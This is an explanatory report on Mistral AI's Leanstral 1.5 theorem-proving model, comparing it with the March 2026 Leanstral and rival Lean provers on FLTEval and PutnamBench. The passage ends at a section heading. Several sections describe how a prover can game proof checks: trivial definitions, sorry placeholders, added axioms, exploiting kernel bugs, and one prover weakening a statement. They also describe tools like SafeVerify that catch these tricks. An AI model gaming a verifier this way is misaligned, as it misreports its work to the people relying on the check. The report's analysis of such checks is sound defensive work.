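# How much Leanstral 1.5 improved on the March 2026 Leanstral, and how it compares with rival Lean provers

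## What Leanstral is and what counts as a solved problem

Leanstral is the name of two language models that the French company Mistral AI released in 2026 for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Both write in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant (software that checks a proof step by step). The first model, called the "March Leanstral" in this report, came out on 16 March, and Leanstral 1.5 followed around the end of June. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run the trained models.

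Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the announcement of the second model, reports scores on five sets of test problems and compares most of them with rival systems' scores. The meaning of those scores depends on what Lean accepts as a proof and how many tries the model had.

### A theorem, a proof and a verdict

A theorem in Lean is a piece of code. Here is a complete one:

```
theorem tiny : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
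```

The formal statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof is the part after the `:=`. `rfl`, short for reflexivity, is a tactic, which is a small program that tries to construct a proof. It succeeds when both sides of an equation compute to the same value. Lean runs the tactic to build a proof term (the whole argument written out in Lean's core logic). The kernel, a small trusted program, then checks that the term proves the statement. It accepts this one, so later proofs may use `tiny`.

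A failed attempt looks like this:

```
theorem wrong : 1 ≠ 1 := by decide
```

The tactic `decide` tries to prove a statement by computing whether it is true. For `1 ≠ 1`, Lean returns an error saying that `decide` "proved that the proposition 1 ≠ 1 is false". The kernel receives no proof to check, so there is no theorem. Error messages are important for AI provers because a model can use them to revise its proof and try again.

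Under this arrangement, the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes even the part of Lean that translates a user's code into core logic as "untrusted by design", so the kernel has to catch bad terms on its own. A language model can be untrusted in the same way, and if it produces nonsense for an hour, only time is lost.

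That holds as long as the kernel is sound. The postmortem concerns a bug, found and fixed in July 2026, that let a false proof through. De Moura attributes it to a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean has since added four more kernels so that users can recheck a proof with several independent programs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had yet to see an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Kernel bugs are therefore a small worry for readers of benchmark scores, and the larger worries concern what the kernel doesn't check.

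### What a compiling proof leaves open

When a file compiles, the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement, given the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in that file and in the libraries it imports. This is a strong guarantee, but a narrow one. Consider an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, adapted from an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Lean project:

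```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (h : n ≥ 3) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by sorry
```

This code compiles but has two problems. The first is that the statement is false. In Lean the natural numbers `ℕ` include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. An expert can see this at a glance in two lines of code, but not when the statement rests on thousands of lines of definitions, as it can in larger projects. The mismatch can also be open. OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

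The other defect is `sorry`, a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a claim without proof for now. Lean prints a warning at the line that contains `sorry`, but not at a later theorem that relies on `fermat`. One could then use `fermat` to "prove" that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, and the editor would show its usual marks of success. An added axiom has much the same effect. After the line `axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5`, Lean will accept `shortcut` as a proof that 2 + 2 = 5, because axioms need no proof.

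The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A normal proof depends on at most three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the proof relies on a `sorry` anywhere, the list also includes `sorryAx`, and any axiom the user added appears under its own name. The security firm Trail of Bits used this list in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), where an extra axiom revealed a false proof that the editor had marked as checked.

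SafeVerify automates this kind of inspection. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, it takes two compiled files. The target file contains the statements to prove, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the submission contains the prover's work. SafeVerify first replays the contents of both files through the kernel, which catches theorems added to Lean's memory without being checked. It then checks that each item in the target appears in the submission with the same name, kind (theorem or definition) and type. A theorem's type is its statement, so a submission that proved 1 ≤ 2 under the name `tiny` would fail here. Finally, it rejects the submission if anything in it depends on an axiom beyond the standard three, which catches both `sorry` and `shortcut`.

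On Lean's discussion forum, Rute (2025) argued that a checker needs a separate reference copy of the statement because the party supplying the proof may be untrusted. Lean's developers now offer a stricter tool that works the same way, called comparator, which also builds the submission inside a sandbox so that hostile code cannot tamper with the check. The newest edition of The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends comparator for them.

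Even the strictest of these tools doesn't check whether the target statement is the right one. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026), a system for mathematicians who work with AI provers, reflects this limit in its labels. A proof is "formalized" once it compiles without `sorry` and "verified" once it also passes SafeVerify, but only a human can mark it "audited", meaning that the statement expresses what its author intended. If the target leaves a definition blank, SafeVerify also accepts any definition of the right type, even a silly one, unless a theorem in the target constrains it.

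The benchmark's creators wrote a fixed formal statement of each problem, and a problem counts as solved when the prover produces an acceptable proof of that statement. If the statement misrepresents the original competition problem, every prover that attempts the same version faces the same error. A comparison between provers can therefore still be valid when some statements are wrong, but those errors are a bigger problem for a claim such as "this model can do Putnam problems".

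Mistral AI uses its own fork (a modified copy) of SafeVerify in one of the two training environments described below. The July post does not say what Mistral changed or which checker graded the benchmark runs.

### The two releases

Mistral AI's model cards, *Leanstral 2603* and *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, both list 119 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The two models also share a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains 128 sub-networks called experts and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only 4 of them. Each token therefore uses about 6.5 billion parameters, which Mistral's blog posts round down to 6 billion. This keeps the computation per token close to that of a much smaller model, but the machine still has to hold all 119 billion parameters in memory. Mistral's sample command for running version 1.5 splits the model across four processors.

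Both models have a context window of 256,000 tokens, the most text they can process at once. Mistral recommends using no more than 200,000 with version 1.5. Both models are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

The card for Leanstral 1.5 also lists the March Leanstral as its base model. On Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, that label normally means that the new model started from the old one's weights. Any difference between the two models' scores should therefore come from further training or from the test conditions, not from a bigger network. Those conditions include the token budget and the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs Lean and returns the errors.

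Mistral AI's documentation page for the March model, *Leanstral* (2026), gives 30 June 2026 as the hosted version's retirement date and Leanstral 1.5 as its replacement. The documentation dates version 1.5 to the same day, two days before the blog post. At launch, the successor's page, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, listed it as a "Labs" model with a price of $0. By late November, Mistral had marked it as deprecated, with a deprecation date of 29 September 2026 and a notice that the company is phasing it out, but the page gave no retirement date or replacement. This matters to anyone planning to build on Mistral's free service, though the licence lets people who have downloaded the weights keep running the model, and repeating Mistral's tests, after the service closes.

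### How Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5

Mistral AI describes three training stages. Mid-training generally means continuing a model's original training, in which it learns to predict the next token, on text chosen for the task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The post does not include details of the data used in each stage or how much each stage contributed, so readers can't tell from it which stages produced the gains over the March version.

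It does name the reinforcement learning algorithm, CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). CISPO begins by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a theorem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes tokens in the successful attempts more likely and tokens in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to those differences (which many implementations rescale).

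Training makes several updates from one batch of attempts, so after the first update, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the attempts. To correct for this, each token gets an importance weight, which is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If a token's probability has gone from 1% to 5%, its weight is 5, and a few tokens like that can swamp all the others. Two older algorithms, PPO and GRPO, ignore a token once its weight has moved too far in the direction training was already pushing it. In experiments at MiniMax, this was the main cause of poor learning, because some tokens dropped out after the first update and contributed nothing afterwards. CISPO keeps the token and caps its weight. With a cap of 2, the token in the example counts double instead of fivefold.

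The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that capping the weights makes each update slightly wrong on average but makes updates vary less. It adds that mixture-of-experts models are prone to numerical problems with these weights. That would be a sensible reason to choose CISPO for a network with 128 experts, though the post does not give Mistral's reasons. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also cites a comparison of recent methods in which CISPO performed best in the long run.

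Mistral ran this training in two environments. In the simpler, multi-turn environment, the model receives a theorem statement and must either prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, the Lean compiler returns any errors, and the model revises and resubmits until a proof compiles or the budget runs out. Given the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem above, a model could use up its budget trying to prove it. To succeed, it has to disprove the statement by offering the zeros as a counterexample, which Lean can confirm. Mistral describes success in this environment as a proof that compiles. A bare `sorry` also compiles, with a warning, so there must be some further filter, but the post does not describe it.

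In the other environment, which Mistral calls the code agent environment, the model works in an ordinary file system, as a programmer would. It edits files, runs commands, and queries the Lean language server, a background program that reports errors, the type of each expression, and the goals that remain unproved at a given line. A task might be to complete the half-finished proofs in a repository, which can mean first inventing and proving auxiliary lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove the main ones). When the model has finished, Mistral's fork of SafeVerify checks the result against a list of target theorems. Some of this setup predates version 1.5, since Mistral AI wrote in March that it had trained the first Leanstral to work with lean-lsp-mcp, a connector that gives AI agents access to the same language server.

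Long tasks overflow the context window, so the scaffold compacts the context by replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary. In the model card's sample configuration, this happens at 168,000 tokens. The Lean files on disk don't change, so finished lemmas survive even if the summary leaves them out. Mistral reports that one proof, about a data structure called an AVL tree, went through 22 compactions.

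Training a model through such breaks takes some care because its context changes abruptly in the middle of a task. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes one solution, which also uses CISPO. Each step becomes a separate training example that pairs the model's context with what it did next, so it doesn't matter whether the context grew by one message or was replaced by a summary. The post does not say whether Mistral did the same. Either way, practice with compaction is a plausible source of improvement on long proofs, and the March announcement does not mention such practice.

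### Counting attempts

Language models answer with some randomness, so the same model may prove a theorem on one try and fail on the next. Benchmark results therefore come as pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k separate attempts solves. One could measure it by making exactly k attempts at each task, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include at least one success:

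pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks come from the n−c failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all tasks.

If a model solves a task in c = 2 of n = 8 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 for k = 1. For k = 4, C(6, 4) = 15 of the C(8, 4) = 70 possible selections contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. For k = 8 the result is 1, because the only possible selection includes both successes. A second task that the model fails in all eight attempts scores 0 for every k. A benchmark made up of these two tasks has a pass@1 of 12.5%, a pass@4 of about 39% and a pass@8 of 50%, all from the same sixteen attempts.

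Comparing one model's pass@8 score with another's pass@1 therefore does little to show which model is better. Pass@8 is still useful in Lean because the checker automatically finds any correct proof among the eight attempts, so anyone willing to run them all can get the pass@8 result. In many other fields, the user would have to work out which of the eight answers is right. Each attempt can take a lot of compute, though. Mistral's main PutnamBench result is a pass@8 with up to 4 million tokens per attempt, more than fifteen times what fits in the context window.

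The release posts do not give n or name an estimator. In March, Mistral AI published scores only on FLTEval, a benchmark it built from the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and presented as a move away from competition mathematics. In July it added four sets of self-contained problems, without giving the March model's scores on them. The posts therefore allow a direct comparison of the two Leanstrals only on FLTEval.

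| Benchmark | What it asks | Size | Score for March Leanstral | Score for Leanstral 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTEval | Complete the proofs, and correctly define the new concepts, in real pull requests (proposed changes) to the Fermat's Last Theorem project | Not given in the posts | Yes | Yes |
| PutnamBench | Prove formal versions of problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition | 672 problems | No | Yes |
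| miniF2F | Prove statements ranging from elementary exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Validation and test sets, sizes not given in the posts | No | Yes |
| FATE-H | Prove graduate-level statements in abstract algebra | 100 problems (calculated: 87 solved is reported as 87%) | No | Yes |
| FATE-X | Prove PhD-level statements in abstract algebra | 100 problems (calculated: 34 solved is reported as 34%) | No | Yes |

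## Comparing the two Leanstral models on repository tasks (FLTEval)

FLTEval is the only benchmark with published scores for both Leanstral models. With one attempt per task, the score rose from 21.9 in March to 28.9 in July. With eight attempts, Leanstral 1.5 reached 43.2. These are large gains, but interpreting them requires knowing how Mistral built and graded the tasks, and the posts leave out much of that.

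### What a task involves

FLTEval's tasks come from the Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) project. Its listed authors are the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Richard Taylor, but other people contribute through pull requests. In *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)*, Buzzard (2025) wrote that to get more people involved, he had to "state more sorries, and set more tasks", meaning that he leaves a `sorry` for somebody else to replace with a proof.

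Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / imperialcollegelondon/flt issues and pull requests* lists some of the repository's pull requests. One contributor "Completed a few sorries" in a file on module topology, and another proved a lemma called `Hurwitz.exists_near`. Pull requests like these would make good test tasks because one could delete the contributor's proof and ask a model to write a new one. "Fix LaTeX error and warning" would not, because it leaves nothing to prove. Ecosyste.ms has counted 744 pull requests in the repository, but Mistral doesn't explain in its posts how it chose among them or how many tasks it kept.

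In March, Mistral AI described the job as completing all the proofs and new definitions in a pull request, which is closer to a contributor's daily work than solving a competition problem. A reader can understand most Putnam statements with little more than Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, while a theorem in the FLT project may depend on definitions that exist nowhere else. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether Lean code matches the mathematics it is meant to express, includes FLT among its example projects because interpreting a single result in such a project can mean following it through several of the project's own definitions.

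Because FLTEval uses real pull requests, the contributors' solutions are online, and a model trained on the repository may have seen them. Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, worked mainly in Rocq, another proof assistant, partly to reduce the same problem with miniF2F and PutnamBench. Mistral does not say in its release posts whether it kept the FLT repository out of its training data. The other models in the comparison may also have seen the solutions, though not necessarily to the same degree, because the models' training data ended at different times.

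### Grading a definition

The definitions are harder to grade than the proofs. Suppose that a task asks a model to define even numbers and prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def MyEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := sorry

theorem myEven_add (a b : ℕ) (ha : MyEven a) (hb : MyEven b) :
    MyEven (a + b) := by sorry
```

A model could replace the first `sorry` with `True`, which makes every number even. The theorem is then trivial to prove and the file compiles. Adding a second theorem, that 1 is not even, would rule out this answer, but the model could then define `MyEven n` as `n ≠ 1`. Two natural numbers other than 1 never add up to 1, so both theorems hold even though the definition still counts 3 as even.

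SafeVerify lets a submission fill in a blank definition freely, so it would accept either answer for the version of the task that answer matches. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, a submission can also change a finished definition that uses an unfinished one, so a model that has to fill in one definition may be able to rewrite others that build on it.

A stricter benchmark could keep the human contributor's definition and require a proof that the model's version is equivalent, or it could use tests. In five larger Rocq projects, Viennot and colleagues asked agents to write definitions, functions and lemmas from a description in ordinary language. Their software then rebuilt each project in a separate directory, compiled a test suite against it, and listed the assumptions behind each test. Such tests catch only the mistakes their author thought of, as the second theorem about even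 numbers shows.

A third option is to have a person or another model read the result. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) breaks a theorem into smaller statements and proves them one at a time. Whenever a file compiles, a separate agent checks whether it still proves the original statement. While the system was working on a theorem of Burnside, one helper statement compiled, but the checking agent rejected it because the prover had weakened the statement. The system then rewrote its plan. However, a model that reviews statements can also make mistakes.

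Mistral does not say in its release posts which of these methods, if any, it used for FLTEval, or how many tasks require new definitions. The grading rule matters little if only a few do, but if most do, a lenient rule could raise every model's score and would most help the models that are quickest to find an easy definition.

### What the score counts

Mistral reports FLTEval results as plain numbers, such as 28.9, but gives FATE-H and FATE-X results as percentages. The 28.9 probably means 28.9% of tasks, because pass@k is normally a share of tasks and the March description suggests that a model must finish everything in a pull request to succeed. The published numbers would also fit a score that gave partial credit, for example for proving four lemmas out of five. The calculations below assume that each score is the percentage of tasks completed.

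On that assumption, the scores hint at the benchmark's size. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 23.7. If each score comes from a single run, Sonnet solved at least one more task than Haiku, so one task is worth at most about 0.8 points after allowing for rounding, which implies at least 125 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6. The only total below 250 that fits all three scores is 139, with Haiku solving 32 tasks, Sonnet 33 and Opus 55. Leanstral 1.5's score of 43.2 would then mean it solved 60 tasks.

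This calculation uses rounded numbers, so the match could be a coincidence. The March model's score of 31.9 with sixteen attempts does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 139, though it could be an average over more attempts. Anyone can check by counting the tasks in FLTEval, which Mistral AI released as open source in July.

### The gain since March

The table combines the scores from both posts. Mistral gave dollar costs for the March model but not for Leanstral 1.5, so the latter are calculated from Mistral's claim that Leanstral 1.5 beat Opus 4.6 "at one-seventh the cost". Opus cost $1,650 to run in March, and a seventh of that is about $236 for eight attempts at every task, or $29 for one.

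| Attempts per task | March Leanstral: score | March Leanstral: cost | Leanstral 1.5: score | Leanstral 1.5: cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | $18 | 28.9 | About $29 |
| 2 | 26.3 | $36 | Not given | |
| 4 | 29.3 | $72 | Not given | |
| 8 | 31.0 | $145 | 43.2 | About $236 |
| 16 | 31.9 | $290 | Not given | |

With one attempt, the new model gained 7.0 points, or 32%. With eight attempts, it gained 12.2 points (39%) measured from a March score of 31.0, or 11.3 points (35%) measured from 31.9. The March table lists 31.0 as the March model's pass@8 and 31.9 as its pass@16, but the July post gives 31.9 as its pass@8 and does not explain the difference.

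Even if 31.9 is the March model's score for sixteen attempts, Leanstral 1.5 beat it by 11.3 points with eight. It probably also cost less, at about $236 compared with $290.

An attempt with the new model seems to cost about 60% more than one with the old model. The estimate of $29 is rough because "one-seventh" may be rounded, and anything from about $27 to $32 would fit. The post doesn't specify whether the new model processes more text per attempt or whether Mistral priced the text differently. Users of Mistral's free service did not pay these amounts.

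Leanstral 1.5 costs more per attempt, so a fairer comparison gives both models the same budget, and Leanstral 1.5 still scores higher. It scored 43.2 for $236. The same money would pay for about thirteen attempts with the March model, which would score between 31.0 and 31.9. At the low end, a single $29 attempt with Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9, while the March model needed four attempts, costing $72, to reach 29.3.

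It is unclear from the posts how much of the improvement came from the model itself. In March, Mistral ran its tests in its own coding agent, Mistral Vibe, without modifying it for the evaluation. The July post does not specify the agent or token budget used for FLTEval. It repeats the March model's pass@1 score exactly, so Mistral may have reused the old result instead of testing both models under the same conditions. If so, a newer version of Vibe or a larger token budget could account for part of the gain.

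### Some tasks are much easier than others

With eight attempts per task instead of one, Leanstral 1.5's score rose from 28.9 to 43.2. The gain would be much larger if every task were equally hard. Each attempt would then have a 71.1% chance of failing, so all eight would fail about 7% of the time (0.711^8 ≈ 0.07), and the model would solve about 93% of the tasks.

The actual figure is less than half of that because the successes are concentrated in some of the tasks. If both of its scores come from the same eight attempts, Leanstral 1.5 failed every attempt on 56.8% of the tasks. On the other 43.2%, about two in three attempts succeeded (28.9 / 43.2 = 0.67).

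The same calculation gives about 70% for the March model with either baseline. By this rough measure, Leanstral 1.5 can solve more tasks than the March model but is no more consistent on the ones it can solve. Users can therefore use it for tasks that the March model almost never solved, whereas better consistency alone would only have saved them some repeated attempts.

Each doubling of attempts added fewer points to the March model's score than the one before, although Mistral wrote that the score "continues to scale linearly". Going from one attempt to two added 4.4 points, and the next three doublings added 3.0, 1.7 and 0.9, with the last costing an extra $145. Leanstral 1.5 gained 14.3 points over its first three doublings, compared with 9.1 for the March model, so extra attempts help the new version more. Without its scores for two, four and sixteen attempts, there is no way to tell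 whether its gains were also shrinking by the eighth.

### Claude and the larger open models

Mistral compared the March Leanstral with three of Anthropic's Claude models and three open-weight models from other companies. The March table doesn't list the number of attempts for the Claude models, which suggests each had one attempt.

| Model | Attempts per task | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | 8 | 43.2 | About $236 (calculated) |
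| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 39.6 | $1,650 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 1 | 28.9 | About $29 (calculated) |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 25.4 | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 23.7 | $549 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 23.0 | $184 |
| March Leanstral | 1 | 21.9 | $18 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Not given | About 20.1 | Not given |
| GLM5 | Not given | About 16.6 | Not given |

The open models are roughly three to eight times the size of Leanstral, with 397 billion parameters in Qwen3.5, 744 billion in GLM5 and about a trillion in Kimi-K2.5. They also use more parameters for each token, between 17 and 40 billion against Leanstral's 6.5 billion. Even so, the March Leanstral beat Kimi-K2.5 and GLM5 with a single attempt, and with two attempts it scored 26.3, slightly more than Qwen3.5 did with four. Leanstral 1.5 beats Qwen3.5's four-attempt score with one attempt. These rivals are general-purpose models, so the comparison mainly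 shows how much specialised training can improve a smaller model.

With one attempt each, the March Leanstral trailed all three Claude models, although it came within two points of Haiku and Sonnet at a small fraction of the cost. Leanstral 1.5 leads Sonnet by 5.2 points and Haiku by 5.9, but trails Opus 4.6 by 10.7. The claim that Leanstral 1.5 surpasses Opus depends on giving Leanstral eight attempts and Opus one.

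Leanstral's lead over Opus in that comparison is 3.6 points, which would be five tasks if the benchmark has 139. Opus might close the gap with a second attempt, since the March Leanstral gained 4.4 points from a second attempt. But that would double Opus's cost to $3,300, so Leanstral would still be much cheaper.

The choice of scaffold could also change the result by this much. Mistral tested the March Leanstral and its rivals in Vibe, where Leanstral is a built-in mode. Viennot and colleagues gave four models three different sets of tools for the same Rocq problems. With tools that their system had developed for AI agents, the models solved at least 30 percentage points more problems than with a compiler alone. That comparison is extreme, since any serious scaffold offers more than a compiler. Compared with an established set of Rocq tools, the new set still added between 4 points (for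 Claude Opus 4.8) and 15 points (for Claude Haiku 4.5).

All four of those differences are larger than Leanstral 1.5's 3.6-point lead over Opus 4.6. They come from self-contained problems in another proof assistant, so they don't show that Opus would have done better on FLTEval in a different scaffold, but they do make it unwise to read much into the lead. The sevenfold cost difference is more reliable, because no plausible change of tools would close it.

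### When eight attempts are a fair comparison

Comparing eight attempts with one is reasonable for a user with a fixed theorem to prove, because Lean checks which attempts succeed, so the failed ones take money and time but no effort from her. She cares about the total cost of getting a proof, so the cheaper model is the better choice if eight of its attempts find more proofs than one attempt by the expensive model.

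She could also combine the two models by running Leanstral first and paying for Opus only on the theorems Leanstral failed to prove. This addresses the main weakness of repeated attempts, which do little when a task is too hard for the model. For example, when Li and colleagues ran their prover with different Claude models on four graduate-level theorems, Haiku 4.5 did not finish the two longer proofs within twelve hours, while Opus 4.7 completed them in under four hours each, for $220.50 and $127.28. Haiku's lower price per token didn't always make it cheaper, either. On one of the shorter proofs, Haiku cost $26.24 and Opus $13.53, because Haiku split the theorem into nine statements where Opus needed three.

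Eight attempts are less useful when the model has to write definitions, because a wrong definition can still compile. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct definition, a 30% chance of producing a wrong one that compiles, and a 40% chance of failing to compile. A grader who knows the right answer would report a pass@8 of about 94%, the chance that at least one of the eight attempts is correct. But a user who picks at random from the files that compile will get a correct definition only about half the time. To do better, the user has to read the candidates and understand the mathematics.

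The $236 doesn't include that work, which grows with the number of attempts because eight runs can produce eight different definitions that all compile. With a single attempt from Opus, she would have only one candidate to read, though it could also be wrong. FLTEval includes both kinds of task, so its pass@8 score overstates what a user could get without expert review. The size of the overstatement depends on how many of the tasks involve definitions.

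### Newer results on Fermat's Last Theorem

Opus 4.6 was already an outdated baseline by the end of the summer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, working largely on its own. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7–17 August 2026, about six weeks after Mistral announced Leanstral 1.5. The proof contains no `sorry` and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

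This was one very large proof, not a run of FLTEval, so it doesn't provide a score to compare with 43.2. Mistral also had a different goal, which was to offer a small model that people can run cheaply on their own machines. Still, a Claude model has now proved the whole theorem that the FLT project is working towards, and the 39.6 that Opus 4.6 scored in March is weak evidence of how the newest Claude models would do on individual pull requests. Anthropic's proof is also public, which gives future models another source of related Lean code before they are tested.

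Mistral produced all the FLTEval scores known as of early December 2026, including the scores for rival models. An independent run of both Leanstrals and a current Claude model, with the same scaffold and several attempts for each, would resolve most of the uncertainty about the ranking.

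## Comparing rival provers on Putnam competition problems

Mistral AI used PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, to compare Leanstral 1.5 with systems that other teams built to write Lean proofs. Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the problems (87.4%), with eight attempts at each. Mistral AI reports that this is seven more than ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved, and that the only provers ranked higher work under different conditions, but both claims depend on what one counts.

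### What PutnamBench asks

The yearly Putnam exam has twelve problems worth ten points each. The median score is usually two or less out of 120, according to Logical Intelligence, the company behind a rival prover called Aleph. In *PutnamBench*, Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) translated 640 Putnam problems into formal statements by hand and found that the provers of the time could solve only a handful. The Lean version has since grown to 672 problems.

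Here is one of the shorter statements, Problem B3 from 2017, as Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) print it in their paper on Maestro, a newer prover described below:

```
theorem putnam_2017_b3
  (f : ℝ → ℝ) (c : ℕ → ℝ)
  (hc : ∀ n, c n = 0 ∨ c n = 1)
  (hf : ∀ x, f x = ∑' n : ℕ, (c n) * x^n) :
  f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)
```

The function `f` is an infinite sum of powers of x, and `hc` is the hypothesis that each coefficient is 0 or 1. The original problem is to prove that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. But Lean applies a function before it divides, so `f 1/2` means f(1) divided by 2.

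That slip makes the statement false. A finite sum of powers of 2/3 has a denominator that divides a power of three, so it can't equal 3/2. Infinitely many coefficients must therefore be 1, and the sum diverges at x = 1. Lean assigns 0 to a divergent sum, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational. A prover can only disprove this version. Writing `f (1/2)` fixes the problem.

Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, according to the benchmark's website, Trishul Lab's *PutnamBench*. For these, the benchmark keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so that one can test a prover with or without it. Lwin's *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) compares leaderboard totals for the version that supplies the answer. Proving that a given answer is right can be much easier than finding it, so a prover's percentage on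 this version is weak evidence of how it would do in the exam itself. Mistral does not say in its post which version Leanstral attempted.

### One agent in a loop

Leanstral 1.5 is a single model that writes Lean code, reads the errors and revises. AxProverBase, one of the three rivals in Mistral's comparison, puts a general-purpose model through a similar loop. Requena, Letson and colleagues describe it as a deliberately simple baseline in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 proposes a proof and Lean compiles it. If the proof doesn't compile, the model updates its notes on what it has learned and tries again, up to 50 times. Once a proof compiles, a second agent checks that the theorem statement is unchanged and that the proof uses no tricks.

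Letting a model revise its proof in a loop greatly improves its results. Requena and colleagues tested four models on a sample of 100 problems, and each solved only about 5% when it had to write a whole proof without feedback, even with 20 tries. Returning Lean's errors to the model gave the largest improvement, followed by letting it keep notes, while search tools helped less. With all three, AxProverBase solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run per problem.

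One of those tools lets the model search the web for proof strategies. Requena and colleagues allowed this because they wanted a practical system and think the main bottleneck is writing Lean that compiles, not finding the argument. Web search matters for Mistral's comparison, as explained below.

Seed-Prover 1.5 (J. Chen, W. Chen and colleagues, 2025) also contains an agent of this kind, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 for anything else. The agent submits one lemma at a time, and the system stores each lemma that compiles so it doesn't have to be written again. The agent can also search Mathlib and run Python, for example to test a claim on some numbers.

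Working alone, this agent solved 359 of 660 problems (54.4%). It had eight attempts at each problem, and an attempt that reached its text limit could continue from a summary, for up to eight rounds. Even then, each attempt could use only about an eighth as much text as one of Leanstral's (calculated), so skill doesn't explain the whole difference between 359 and Leanstral's 587.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

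The full Seed-Prover system surrounds the agent with two more models, which plan the proof before anyone tries to complete it. The plan takes the form of a Lean sketch. A sketch for a simple fact about divisibility might look like this:

```
lemma two_dvd (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
lemma three_dvd (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry

theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
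  have h2 := two_dvd n
  have h3 := three_dvd n
  omega
```

Neither lemma has a proof yet, but Lean can already check that the theorem follows from them. That leaves two smaller problems, which the system can work on at the same time.

To produce such a sketch, a natural-language prover first writes an informal proof, which the sketch model then turns into Lean. During training, the sketch model was rewarded only for sketches that compiled, had at least three lemmas and scored well with a language model judge. A single false lemma disqualified a sketch.

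The Lean agent then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can do neither, the system writes a new informal proof for that lemma and splits it again. If the agent shows that a lemma is false, the sketch model revises the plan. If a problem remains unsolved after four levels of splitting, the system starts over and can reuse the lemmas it has already proved.

The full system solved 580 of the 660 problems (87.9%), 221 more than the agent alone. Some of that gain must come from extra computing, since the full system used as much as 10 days of H20 processor time on each problem.

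Hilbert, an earlier system, also splits theorems into lemmas and splits the difficult ones again. It uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for informal reasoning and a specialised model for the Lean proofs. It solved 462 of 660 problems after very heavy sampling.

Aleph uses a similar cycle of breaking a problem into parts, trying to prove them in Lean, and adjusting the plan according to which parts succeed. Logical Intelligence calls it an orchestration layer because it can run on different underlying models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it had solved 668 of the 672 problems by January 2026. The company has published far less about Aleph's design than the other teams have about theirs, so it's hard to tell how much of this success came from Aleph rather than GPT-5.2.

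### Revising the whole plan

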